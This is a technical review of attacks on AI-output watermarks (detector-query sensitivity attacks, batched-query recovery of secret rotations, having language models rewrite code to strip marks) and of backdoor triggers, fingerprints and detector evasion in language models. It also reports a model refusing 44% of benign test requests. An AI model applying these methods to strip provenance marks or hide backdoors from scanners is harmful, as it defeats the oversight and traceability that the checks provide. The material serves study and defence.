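Contestants in the first Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS), run by a European network of cryptology researchers, could query a detector over the internet, whereas the attacks on Llama 2 did not use the detector. *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) describes the rules. Each contestant received three marked grey pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and had to make the mark undetectable in all three. The peak signal-to-noise ratio had to stay above 30 decibels, and the highest average won. For each submission, the server reported the picture's ratio and whether the mark was still there.

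The organisers kept the algorithm secret during the first phase, from 15 December 2005 to 15 March 2006, then published it and left the contest open for another three months. At first they allowed 40 queries a day from each internet address. They raised the limit to 5,000 in January and had lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March.

In the first six weeks of the contest, nobody removed the watermark from all three pictures with changes that qualified. The watermark survived some extreme damage, such as darkening a picture until only four shades of grey remained, but rotating a picture by about half a degree or less removed it. Rotations this small are hard to see, but they didn't qualify because the contest compared pictures pixel by pixel and scored the rotated ones at 23 to 29 decibels.

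Craver, Atakli and Yu won the first phase by using the detector to discover how the watermark worked, as they explain in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007). They submitted pictures so damaged that any ordinary watermark should have vanished. When the detector still found the mark, they knew that it relied on whatever they had left intact. This revealed which part of the frequency range held the watermark, and they report that a person guiding the search needs only dozens of queries. They then found that amplifying a few values, only four in one picture, made the detector miss the watermark. Their altered pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.22 decibels.

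Westfeld won the second phase with a version of the sensitivity attack, reaching 57 to 61 decibels after about 100,000 queries per picture. No pixel changed by more than 4 of its 255 brightness steps, and about 95% didn't change at all. Some of the decoder's answers were contradictory. For 308 of the 4,096 values he tested in one frequency, the mark disappeared whether he raised or lowered the value. He suspected that the decoder was blurring the boundary, as a deliberate defence against this attack would. He had to change his method, but the attack still worked.

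The query limit affected the quality of the result more than whether the attack succeeded. Making 100,000 queries takes about 33 days at 3,000 a day, and would take almost seven years at the original limit of 40 a day. But on one picture, Westfeld's refined search reached 49 decibels after about 2,500 queries, which would take 62 days at 40 a day.

The jump from 39 to 58 decibels between the two phases doesn't prove that secrecy protected the watermark. Westfeld thought knowing the algorithm helped him avoid dead ends, but he also had more time and used a different attack. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. The first-phase winners left obvious blocks in their pictures, because concentrating the damage in a few places scores better than spreading a faint change everywhere. The later contest, BOWS-2, used the keyed watermark Broken Arrows.

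### Who can query a detector in 2026?

The contest server was an experiment, but several companies now run detectors for real use. Google DeepMind is opening its SynthID Detector to everyone. It recognises pictures, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Google had marked more than 20 billion items before it added picture checks to the Gemini app, according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The European Broadcasting Union reports that OpenAI released its own checking tool in 2026, and that internet users have made tools they claim can remove SynthID marks.

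Anthropic is more restrictive. As of early December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text-watermark detection as a private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, some other organisations and selected businesses that must check their own output can apply. Anthropic plans to widen access. Its free public checker looks only for content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a file. Taking a screenshot or re-saving the file can remove them.

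| Service | What it looks for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID marks in pictures, video and audio | Anyone, as access expands |
| Gemini, Search and Chrome | SynthID marks in pictures, video and audio | Anyone |
| Anthropic's watermark detection | Claude's mark in text | Eligible organisations and selected businesses |
| Claude Content Checker | Signed credentials in files | Free to use |

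Google also has a detection service for software developers, which would suit automated queries better than a web page. However, Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* describes a tool that uses pixel artefacts and noise patterns to estimate whether AI made a picture. In May 2026 the tool was also in private preview, and Google warned customers not to base important decisions on it alone.

Restricting access to a watermark test leaves outsiders without an easy substitute. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out without the key whether Claude Fable 5.1 had a text watermark, as Anthropic says it does. The study used a published test in which the model copies a string of digits and then chooses one of four words, hundreds of times. If a watermark is active, the model's preference among the words should shift with the digits. The test did not detect a watermark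 in any of ten set-ups.

Desyatirikov shows one way a present-or-absent watermark can fail. SynthID-Text, on which Claude's watermark is based, doesn't mark a word if the same few words before it have already occurred. If a developer counts the user's prompt as part of that history, copying digits from the prompt turns the watermark off where the test measures it. A redesigned test found a clear shift in Fable's choices, but the result was inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, and an unmarked model from another company showed a shift of about the same size.

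An attacker without a detector may be unable to confirm that a text was marked, let alone that the mark is gone. This uncertainty matters more to someone who has a lot to lose if one text is traced than to someone who can rewrite everything heavily and tolerate a few failures.

### Queries fixed in advance

An operator can slow an adaptive attacker by delaying answers or limiting each account, because the attacker must wait for each answer before sending the next query. An attacker who fixes all the queries in advance doesn't have to wait and can divide them among many accounts. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows that such queries are enough to break an earlier defence.

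That defence protected watermarks like the one Gunn and colleagues had published. Nobody without the key can tell the marked noise from ordinary noise, but an attacker who has a marked picture knows that the mark is in the signs of the numbers that make up the noise. The attacker can damage the mark with the smallest changes by flipping the signs of the numbers closest to zero. Lee, Chang and two colleagues applied a secret rotation to the noise, the same one for every picture, so that attackers wouldn't know which changes flip the signs. They proved that an attacker who only sees marked pictures, and can't query the detector, does no better than someone adding random noise.

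To break the watermark, Lee and Chang's attacker adds random disturbances of a suitable size to copies of one marked sample, submits all the altered copies to the detector at once, and keeps the disturbances that erased the mark. These are slightly biased toward the hidden axes of the rotation, so a standard statistical method can recover the axes from them. The attack used d² queries, where d is how many numbers are in the starting noise, or about 268 million queries for d = 16,384. It recovered a good approximation of all the axes in every test, the largest of which took about 23 hours on five graphics processors.

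A rotation of this size has about 134 million independent numbers, far too many to guess, but the attack needs only two yes-or-no answers for each. As with the pattern of plus and minus signs, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the size of the secret, not exponentially. Because the rotation never changes, the attacker does this work once and can then remove the watermark from any number of pictures with little extra effort.

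The 23-hour attack would be much harder to carry out against a public service. The test made more than 3,000 queries a second, but the image generator takes 2.5 seconds to make one picture, so the test must have queried the detector on the noise directly. Real detectors accept pictures and have to estimate the noise. Under BOWS's limit of 3,000 queries a day, the attack would also need about 90,000 accounts for a full day. The attack is far more practical for someone with a leaked or reconstructed copy of the detector. Lee and Chang point to a popular open-source project that tries to imitate Google's detector.

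### A fresh secret for each picture

Lee and Chang's replacement keeps the long-term rotation but adds a new one for every picture. Half of the noise encodes a random number. The detector reads this number using the long-term secret, works out the picture's own rotation from it, and then checks the signs in the other half of the noise.

The first half, which depends only on the long-term secret, withstands more errors than the second. If an attacker disturbs the picture without knowing the rotations, the errors spread evenly, and the second half fails first. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing about the long-term secret from the detector's "no", and what they learn about one picture's rotation is useless for the next. When Lee and Chang repeated their attack against the new scheme, they recovered essentially nothing.

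An attacker with realistic computing power who fixes all queries in advance can provably do no better, apart from a negligible difference, than someone who adds random noise with a budget √2 times as large. The budget is the total size of the change to the starting noise.

The factor √2 comes from the two halves. An attacker may learn which directions belong to which half, though not the exact axes within it, and can then concentrate the whole change on one half. With a budget of ε, each of the d/2 directions receives an average squared change of

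ε² / (d/2) = (√2 ε)² / d,

which is what random noise of size √2 ε would put into every one of the d directions. Lee and Chang show that the factor can't be made smaller. In decibels, the attacker gains only 3.

Random noise is a poor attack. A random change of size 30, nearly a quarter of the length of the original noise, removed the mark from 8% of pictures. Flipping the numbers closest to zero also removed it from 8%. The detector still found the mark in 93% of pictures after fairly heavy JPEG compression.

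The proof covers changes to the starting noise but not attacks on the step that estimates that noise from a picture, a gap that matters for a public detector. Crop-and-resize is one such attack. Lee and Chang tested compression, added noise and regeneration by another model, but not cropping.

The proof also assumes that the attacker finishes querying before receiving the picture to be cleaned. But anyone using an open detector can submit that picture, see the answer, and adjust the picture in response. Lee and Chang don't prove the scheme secure against such adaptive attackers. They sketch how such an attacker might first learn a single picture's rotation and then use it to isolate the long-term secret, though they expect this to take on the order of d² queries again. An attacker who only wants to clean one picture doesn't need either secret and can search for the boundary around that picture,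 as the BOWS contestants did. The fresh rotation doesn't prevent that search, but it should force the attacker to start again with every new picture.

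## Is a watermark that carries more bits harder to remove?

A watermark that carries more bits is usually easier to damage beyond reading, because all the bits share one signal that has to stay faint. A longer message, like a longer key, doesn't stop an attacker who can damage the watermark without guessing anything.

### How the bits share the signal

*Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources* (Merhav and Sabbag, 2007) analyses watermarks that convey only their presence, such as the secret pattern of brightened and darkened pixels described earlier. All n pixel values help decide whether the watermark is present, so the designer can require a false-positive rate that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

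A watermark that carries a message divides the text's tokens among the message's bits. In a text of 200 tokens, a watermark that only shows its presence can use all 200 as evidence, while a 32-bit message leaves about six tokens for each bit. Evidence, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so the evidence for each bit is weaker by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. A user number is also useless unless every bit is right. If each of 32 bits independently has a 95% chance of being read correctly, the whole number has only a 19% chance.

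The designer can strengthen the signal, but this makes the text worse. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* measured this with perplexity, which is how hard a text is for another language model to predict. Unmarked text from the tested model had a perplexity of 3.15. The researchers hid 32 bits in each text and replaced 20% of the words with synonyms. With perplexity capped at 4, their best scheme recovered 72% of the bits, where guessing would get 50%. With a cap of 12, it recovered 90%. After another model paraphrased the text, the scheme recovered only 52%, even with the higher cap.

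*SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a watermark carries zero bits if the marked model must choose every word with exactly the same probabilities as the unmarked model, whatever the key and the message, because the words then don't depend on the message.

This is compatible with *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proves that its 36-bit text watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for an observer who doesn't know the key and sees a single run of the model. Every word keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible keys, but any one key makes some words more likely and others less.

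An observer who can repeat a prompt may notice that skew. Kim and colleagues tested two other multi-bit watermarks that are unbiased on average, running ten prompts 10,000 times each and comparing the next words with those of the unmarked model. The best possible test based on one word would label the marked model's output as marked 46 to 65 percentage points more often than the unmarked model's. Kim and colleagues' own scheme keeps this gap below a limit the designer sets, such as 5 points, but a lower limit leaves less room for the message.

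### Presence outlasts the message

Suppose a watermark consists of 300 binary symbols, and editing flips 40% of them at random. If a detector looks for one known pattern, an unmarked text will match it in 150 places on average, with a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.7. The damaged watermark still matches in about 180 places, which is 3.5 standard deviations above chance. About one in 3,000 unmarked texts would have at least that many matches.

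Reading a message from the same symbols is much harder. The channel capacity, which is the number of message bits that each symbol can reliably carry, follows from the formula given earlier:

C = 1 − h(0.4) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029.

The 300 symbols can therefore carry 300 × 0.029 = 8.7 message bits, enough to tell about 400 users apart.

A longer message is harder to decode because the right message has to match better than every wrong one, and there are more wrong ones. Suppose each message has its own random pattern of 300 symbols, and the decoder picks the pattern with the most matches. The right pattern matches in about 180 places. With an 8-bit message there are 255 wrong patterns, and the best of these typically matches in about 174 places, so the decoder picks the right one only about seven times in ten. (The capacity formula guarantees reliable decoding only for very long messages.) With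 a 32-bit message there are more than four billion wrong patterns, and the best of these typically matches in about 204 places, so the decoder will almost always choose a wrong message even though the watermark is still detectable.

The two limits are closely related. The damaged mark stands out by z = (1 − 2p)√n standard deviations, and when p is near one half, the n symbols can carry about

nC ≈ z² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 z²

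bits. To carry 32 bits, a watermark has to stand out by about 6.7 standard deviations, which takes about 1,100 symbols if 40% of them flip. An attacker who only wants to hide which user made a text can therefore stop long before the mark itself is gone. If half of the symbols flip, the message and the mark both disappear, as Francati and colleagues proved.

### What error-correcting codes add

An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols so that the decoder can repair some of the damage. The simplest code repeats every bit three times, and the decoder takes the majority. Better codes give each message a long pattern that differs from all the others in many places, so a pattern with a few errors is still closest to the right one. *WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the extended Golay code, which turns each 12-bit message into a 24-bit pattern. Any two patterns differ in at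 least eight places, so the decoder can repair up to three errors.

Each 32-bit message used two blocks of a similar error-correcting code, so a 200-token text had to hold 64 bits instead of 32, with less evidence for each bit. Adding the code to an existing watermark called BiMark lowered the share of embedded bits read correctly from 93% to 80%. But the share of complete messages recovered rose from 21% to 81%, because the code repaired most of the errors.

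Their decoder also records a confidence level for each bit. A vote of 100 to 99 and a vote of 100 to 0 produce the same bit, but the decoder flips the first much more readily when it has to change a bit. Park and colleagues then let each token carry evidence for several bits, so that no bit had too little evidence, and recovery reached 90%.

An error-correcting code helps the designer get closer to the channel capacity but can't exceed it. If editing leaves room for only nine bits, no amount of redundancy will make a 32-bit message recoverable.

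Another weakness of ordinary codes is that their patterns follow public rules, so someone who knows the code could check for those rules and find the watermark without the key. A pseudorandom code avoids this because its patterns look random to anyone without the key. The image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song, which crop-and-resize defeated, uses a pseudorandom code.

In a simple version of such a code, the key is a list of small groups of positions, and each group contains an even number of ones. The detector counts how many groups are still even. If each bit flips with probability p, a group of t bits stays even with probability

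½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

A parity check on a group of three bits still holds 76% of the time when 10% of the bits flip, but only 50.4% of the time when 40% do, which is barely above chance. To detect the mark at 3.5 standard deviations above chance with 40% of the bits flipped, the detector would need about 190,000 independent groups, compared with 300 symbols for a known pattern. Hiding the structure in parity checks therefore makes the mark much more fragile, but it also prevents an attacker from learning the mark by averaging many marked pictures, which would work against one fixed pattern.

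### Longer messages in edited text

Park and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in 200-token texts, then tried to read the full watermark message. They used the same scheme for each payload size, so their results show the effect of payload size fairly directly.

| Words replaced | 16-bit message recovered | 24-bit message recovered | 32-bit message recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.0% | 60.1% | 32.1% |
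| 20% | 44.2% | 14.4% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0% |

Small edits do this much damage partly because each one also spoils the evidence after it, as in Kirchenbauer's scheme. Here the damage extends to the next two positions. If an attacker replaces 20% of the tokens at random, only about 51% of positions keep their own token and the two before it (0.8³). A longer context of preceding tokens makes this worse. In a test with another model, recovery of 16-bit messages after 20% replacement fell from 41% to 10% when the researchers used four preceding tokens instead of two.

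Heavier rewriting did more damage than light editing. Translating texts into French and back left 37% of the 16-bit messages readable, while no other scheme in that test kept more than 4%.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* reports worse results, with almost no complete 32-bit messages surviving changes to 10% of the words. Two differences between the tests could explain this. The paper's scheme had no error-correcting code, and the researchers ran the model at a lower temperature, which makes its word choices more predictable and leaves less room for a mark. They consider robust multi-bit watermarking at low distortion and ordinary text lengths an open problem.

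A longer message can also make the watermark's presence harder to detect. A detector usually isn't given the message, so it picks the one that fits the text best. With enough possible messages, one will fit any text fairly well, so the detection threshold has to rise. For BiMark, Park and colleagues found that keeping the false-positive rate at 1% required a threshold of about 4.5 standard deviations with 16-bit messages and 5.6 with 32-bit messages.

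Their own scheme avoids this by using part of the signal only to show that a watermark is present. It adjusts the model's word probabilities ten times for each token, and two of those adjustments follow a pattern that doesn't depend on the message. The threshold stayed near 2.3 for both payloads, but recovery of 32-bit messages from unedited text fell from 90% to 71%.

The same loss appears across different designs. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* tested payloads of 16, 32 and 64 bits in answers of 250 to 350 tokens to 1,000 questions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of marked texts detected fell as the payload grew in every scheme measured. But the comparison leaves out four of the eight rival schemes because their decoders don't report how likely a result is by chance, and one of the remaining four can't carry more than about 17 bits. The full trend from 16 to 64 bits was therefore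 measured in only three rival schemes and two versions of the paper's own.

Better designs can still carry longer messages in unedited text. Guo and colleagues recovered 91.7% of 36-bit messages from 200 tokens, while the strongest rival that leaves average probabilities unchanged managed 28.9%. They also prove a limit on errors after an attack. If T tokens give evidence about a bit, and the average strength of that evidence after the attack is at least Γ on a scale from 0 to 1, then the chance of reading the bit wrongly is at most

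exp(−TΓ²/2).

With Γ = 0.5 and 40 tokens per bit, the limit is 0.7%. If the designer puts four times as many bits into the same text, each bit has ten tokens and the limit rises to 29%. The proof covers attackers who know the algorithm and use other language models to rewrite the text, but not attackers who see the detector's output. It also guarantees nothing once rewriting reduces Γ to zero.

### A 24-bit mark in computer code

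Computer code gives a watermark fewer free choices than prose. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) uses the style of variable names (such as num_val or NumVal) and the choice within eight pairs of equivalent expressions (such as a < b and b > a). A secret key assigns each choice to one bit of a coded 24-bit message, and a vote among the choices assigned to a bit determines its value. The method works on finished code from any model.

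The watermark was tested on 1,750 Python files, some from programming contests and some generated by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. Without an attack, the detector recovered every message. After an attacker renamed eight variables, it recovered 97.6% of messages from medium-sized files with the strongest error-correcting code. On the smallest files, which had room only for the weakest code, it recovered 1.6%. Both the file size and the code differed between these two tests, so they don't show how much the code alone contributed.

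More redundancy also left each bit with fewer votes. A medium-sized file has about 66 votes. The weakest code needs 32 bits, which leaves about two votes per bit, while the strongest needs 56, which leaves little more than one. When the attacker reversed the order of operands throughout, turning a + b into b + a, the strongest code recovered only 30% of messages from medium-sized files. The weakest recovered 42% even from the smallest files. On the largest files, which averaged 463 lines, even the weakest code survived 32 renamed variables every time.

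None of these codes helped when another model rewrote the program. The researchers asked a language model to refactor each marked file without changing the program's behaviour.

| Model that rewrote the code | Messages recovered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the last result to incomplete rewriting, since GPT-3.5-turbo often left some variable names unchanged. They prove that if the new code depends only on what the program does, the message survives by chance alone, with a probability of about one in 17 million (1 in 2²⁴). A real model is also given the old variable names and might copy them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that every rewrite removes the message. But the attack needed just one ordinary request per file and no access to the detector, and the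 models used were far less capable than those available now.

An attacker who can query the detector may not need a rewriting model. Choi and colleagues point out that a typical file has 10 to 30 places to change and that an attacker can test them one at a time, so the number of queries grows with the number of places rather than the number of possible combinations, however many bits the message has. They therefore keep the detector private and suggest limits such as three queries per file.

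### Broken Arrows against two neural watermarks

Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows, a 2008 watermark that shows only whether an image is marked, with VideoSeal and TrustMark, neural watermarks that carry messages of 256 and 100 bits. To make the comparison fair, they turned VideoSeal and TrustMark into presence detectors. A neural decoder normally computes one number for each bit and rounds it to 0 or 1. The researchers skipped the rounding, treated the 256 or 100 numbers as a vector, and measured the angle between it and the vector for the expected message. They counted the image as marked if the angle was small enough. Broken Arrows already works this way, using 128 numbers that it extracts from the image with a secret key.

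The experiment used 200 watermarked photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with every watermark scaled to the same strength, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels. All three detectors had a false-positive rate of one in a million. The attacker could make 2,000 yes-or-no queries per picture and tried only changes to the coarsest detail.

To remove the mark from every picture, the attacker had to change the Broken Arrows pictures by nearly 15 decibels more, which means the average change to a pixel was more than five times as large.

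The gap was even wider when the attacker knew everything about the detector, including the secret key of Broken Arrows. Removing the neural marks then took changes of around 60 decibels, an average of about a quarter of one brightness step out of 255 and roughly an eighth of the size of the watermark. Removing Broken Arrows from every picture took changes of around 40 decibels, slightly larger than the watermark.

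The neural watermarks differ from Broken Arrows in more than carrying a message, so the comparison can't show that the message made them weak. They also have no secret key, and their decision boundaries are irregular. A network learns from a limited set of pictures, so the region it classifies as marked contains what Gesny and Giboulot call "blind spots", where a tiny change makes the mark disappear. The mathematics of Broken Arrows rules out such spots.

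The blind spots seem a more likely explanation for the gap than the secrecy of the key. Broken Arrows was still much harder to remove when the attacker knew its key, so secrecy can't account for that result. An attacker who only queries the detector doesn't use the key anyway.

The results don't show a clear effect of payload size on robustness. TrustMark carries fewer bits than VideoSeal but was less robust to heavy JPEG compression. A better test would be to train the same network with several payload sizes and attack each version in the same way.

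The 15-decibel gap also depends on how many queries the attacker makes. The attack starts from a picture damaged enough to remove the mark, then gradually reduces the damage. With Broken Arrows, the starting pictures were more damaged, and the attack was still improving slowly when it ran out of queries. Since the attacker with full knowledge needed changes of only about 40 decibels, more queries or a better search could narrow the gap.

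The neural watermarks did better in some tests. Passing a picture through a network that compresses and rebuilds it damaged Broken Arrows more, because the network discards the medium-scale detail that holds much of that watermark. When attacks could change the picture more heavily, with a ratio below 35 decibels, VideoSeal was the hardest to remove. Gesny and Giboulot didn't test cropping or rotation, which modern watermarks usually withstand.

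### What the extra bits are good for

Message bits let an investigator identify which model or user made something, which a shared presence mark can't do. A company could instead give each user a separate presence mark and test a suspect text for every one. This is equivalent to embedding a message, and one of the schemes in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* works much like this. It is practical for short messages, but a 32-bit message would need more than four billion tests.

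For a false-positive rate of one in a million, a watermark that only shows its presence has to stand out by about 4.75 standard deviations. If it also has to identify one of 1,000 users, each user's test has to be 1,000 times stricter, which requires 6.0 standard deviations. The signal, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length, so the text has to be only about 60% longer.

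Extra bits can also reduce false positives if the detector checks for a known message. The probability that an unmarked picture matches all 100 bits of a given message is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Even if the detector accepts up to 25 wrong bits, the probability is less than one in three million. If the message isn't known in advance, the designer can reserve some bits as a checksum, which leaves fewer for the user number. About one random message in 2ᵏ passes a checksum of k bits, so with 16 check bits, ten million unmarked texts would still produce about 150 false messages.

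Low theoretical false-positive rates can be misleading, though. Choi and colleagues give a rate of one in 2²⁴ for their code watermark, but this is the chance of decoding one particular identifier. If the detection service accepted any of 1,000 registered identifiers, the rate would be about one in 17,000. They found no false positives in 1,750 unmarked files, but that is too few files to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

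A very low false-positive rate is also weak evidence that a watermark will survive an attack. Gesny and Giboulot argue that a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after a few ordinary edits is far less useful than a rate of one in a million that holds under every attack.

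## Can a secret trigger in a model be found or disabled?

A trigger is a secret pattern in a model's input, unlike a watermark, which is in its output. To plant a trigger, someone continues the model's training on a mixture of examples. Most pair an ordinary question with an ordinary answer, and the rest pair a question containing the trigger with the behaviour it should switch on. Training changes the weights until the model handles both groups correctly, which it can do only if its answer depends on the trigger. The triggered examples can be a small share of the total. Khilar trained models to agree with a wrong suggestion after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which appeared in 12.5% of the training examples.

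A triggered behaviour may reuse parts the model already has. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which a trigger changes the language of the answer. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. A defender who removed the trigger's heads would probably also damage the model's ordinary language ability.

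Saboteurs, model owners and defenders all use secret triggers. A saboteur plants a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes a coding model write insecure programs. A model's owner plants fingerprints, which are secret questions with unusual answers, and later asks a suspicious service those questions to check whether it runs a stolen copy. A defender can train a model to refuse dangerous requests whenever a secret phrase (a safety trigger) appears in its instructions, or to hide a dangerous ability unless the prompt contains a password. Defenders also plant triggers as bait for attackers, in models called trapdoor networks.

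When a model has a backdoor, the saboteur knows the secret trigger and the defender has to search for it. Any weakness that lets a searcher find a secret piece by piece therefore helps the defender.

### Searching for a trigger nobody has seen

Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers. Suppose a saboteur has trained a road-sign classifier to output "speed limit" whenever a sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The defender doesn't know what the trigger is or which label it produces. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to many different pictures, using the classifier's weights to calculate which pixels to change next.

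Almost any label has some patch that makes the model predict it, so the defender checks whether one label's patch is abnormally small. Suppose the patches for most labels cover about 100 pixels, give or take 10, but the patch for "speed limit" covers only 20. That is eight typical deviations below the rest, which suggests a backdoor. The defender doesn't need to find the attacker's exact sticker, because any patch that small would be suspicious.

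A saboteur can avoid the size test by spreading the trigger thinly over the whole picture. *IU* (2026) describes one such backdoor, which standard detectors mostly missed. Three common removal methods usually lowered its success rate by less than 5%.

Language models are harder to search. A road-sign classifier has a few dozen possible answers to check, but as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, modern language models choose among more than 32,000 tokens at every step. The defender also may not know what the bad behaviour looks like.

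Even a defender who would recognise the behaviour faces a large search. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

combinations. If each token could be tested alone, 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 trials would be enough, because the costs would add instead of multiplying. At a thousand trials a second, the full search would take about 4,000 years and the token-by-token search two and a half minutes.

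Some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained react to a single token from the trigger, and others react to words with a similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words the saboteur never planted could set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a saboteur could train the model further to ignore near misses, so this looseness is not guaranteed. The defender would then face something closer to the 4,000-year search, unless the trigger leaves traces elsewhere.

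### Recovering triggers from language models

Early attempts to find triggers went badly. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, methods that used the model's gradients to search for triggers recovered about 16% of the trigger text. Sampling sentences at random did about as well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did much better in 2026 because they found a way to avoid most of the search. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and a defender can get them to repeat some. The method has four steps:

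1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Collect the fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Score each fragment by how it changes the model's internal attention, how predictable it makes the next words, and how far it moves the answers from normal.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and check whether the answers change sharply.

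This method detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence, and five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. In four of those five, it recovered much or all of the real trigger, and in the fifth it found a different phrase that also worked. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 20%, which would be a problem for a website that hosts thousands of models.

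The method depends on the trigger being a fixed string that appears in the model's unprompted output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a trigger defined by meaning, which requires the user to sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used one setting instead of the full method's 510, so it may understate what the method could find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to infer such triggers from the model's internal activations, and succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

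Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. The raw scores are nearly useless because any further training changes the model's response to much the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean models. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Although the method scores tokens one at a time, it works even if the model's behaviour doesn't react to single tokens, provided that the weights do.

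The results below come from two families of small models, with about 360 million parameters each.

| What the saboteur did | Backdoors from which Khilar's method recovered a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Planted the backdoor above the scanned layers and disguised the lower ones | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the detector's own score low | 0 of 8 |

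Only the last saboteur knew the formula for the detector's score. The one before just kept the backdoor out of the layers that the detector scans. In the best version of each attack, the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. When the backdoor was hidden from the score, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of all eight models, but Khilar's rule for combining the layers missed it. A better rule might recover those triggers, though a saboteur who knew about it could presumably train against it too.

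A defender who can't find the trigger may still notice when it fires. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes on a model's activations separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even when researchers trained them on generic examples without the trigger.

### Fingerprints and password locks

An owner who plants fingerprints in a model needs them to keep working, even though the person trying to find or disable them may hold the weights. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest host who has copied a model and sells access to it. The host knows how the fingerprinting method works but doesn't know the owner's secret questions. The owner can only send questions to the service and read the answers. The host made at least 94% of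 the fingerprint checks fail in nine of the ten schemes tested, and 65% in the tenth.

The host could defeat most of the schemes without finding the secret questions. A model that has memorised an answer gives it an unusually high probability, so the host can watch for words with suspiciously high probability and make the model choose others. Making the question longer or stranger doesn't prevent this. Training the fingerprint in more weakly would make the answer less conspicuous, but fine-tuning would then erase it more easily. Three other schemes use questions made of near-random text, and the host can refuse any input that a small language model rates as too improbable.

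This lowers the quality of the host's service, because some customers' correct answers also look suspicious. Scores on standard tests usually fell by less than 10%, and often by less than 5%. The 94% figure is also a best case for the host in at least one scheme. When the owner asked the same secret question in several wordings, the checks failed about 95% of the time on one model but only about 70% on another.

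The scheme that best resisted attack trains the model to leave a faint watermark whenever it writes about a chosen subject, such as health, instead of relying on memorised answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) introduced the scheme and reported that it survived every attack tested there. But Nasery and colleagues found that the watermark also appeared in answers on other subjects, which let the host learn many of the words it favoured and suppress them.

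Even so, the owner could recover much of the loss by asking more questions. An answer from an unmarked model has a 1% chance of passing as marked, while an answer from the attacked model still passes 35% of the time. Suppose the owner asks 20 questions and requires four marked answers. If the answers are independent, this test catches the stolen model about 96% of the time and wrongly accuses an unmarked one about once in 23,000. However, the host might notice the run of health questions and block them.

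Asking more questions requires more fingerprints, since a host who sees one in use can block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 fingerprints in a single eight-billion-parameter model without much loss of quality. Earlier schemes could plant a few hundred at most. When they planted 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived further training on other data.

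More fingerprints also make false accusations rarer. Suppose the owner picks each secret answer at random from k plausible ones, plants M fingerprints, and claims the model if more than m of them match. The chance of wrongly claiming somebody else's model is then at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

If k = 3 and more than 60% must match, this limit is 24% for ten fingerprints but less than one in a million for a hundred.

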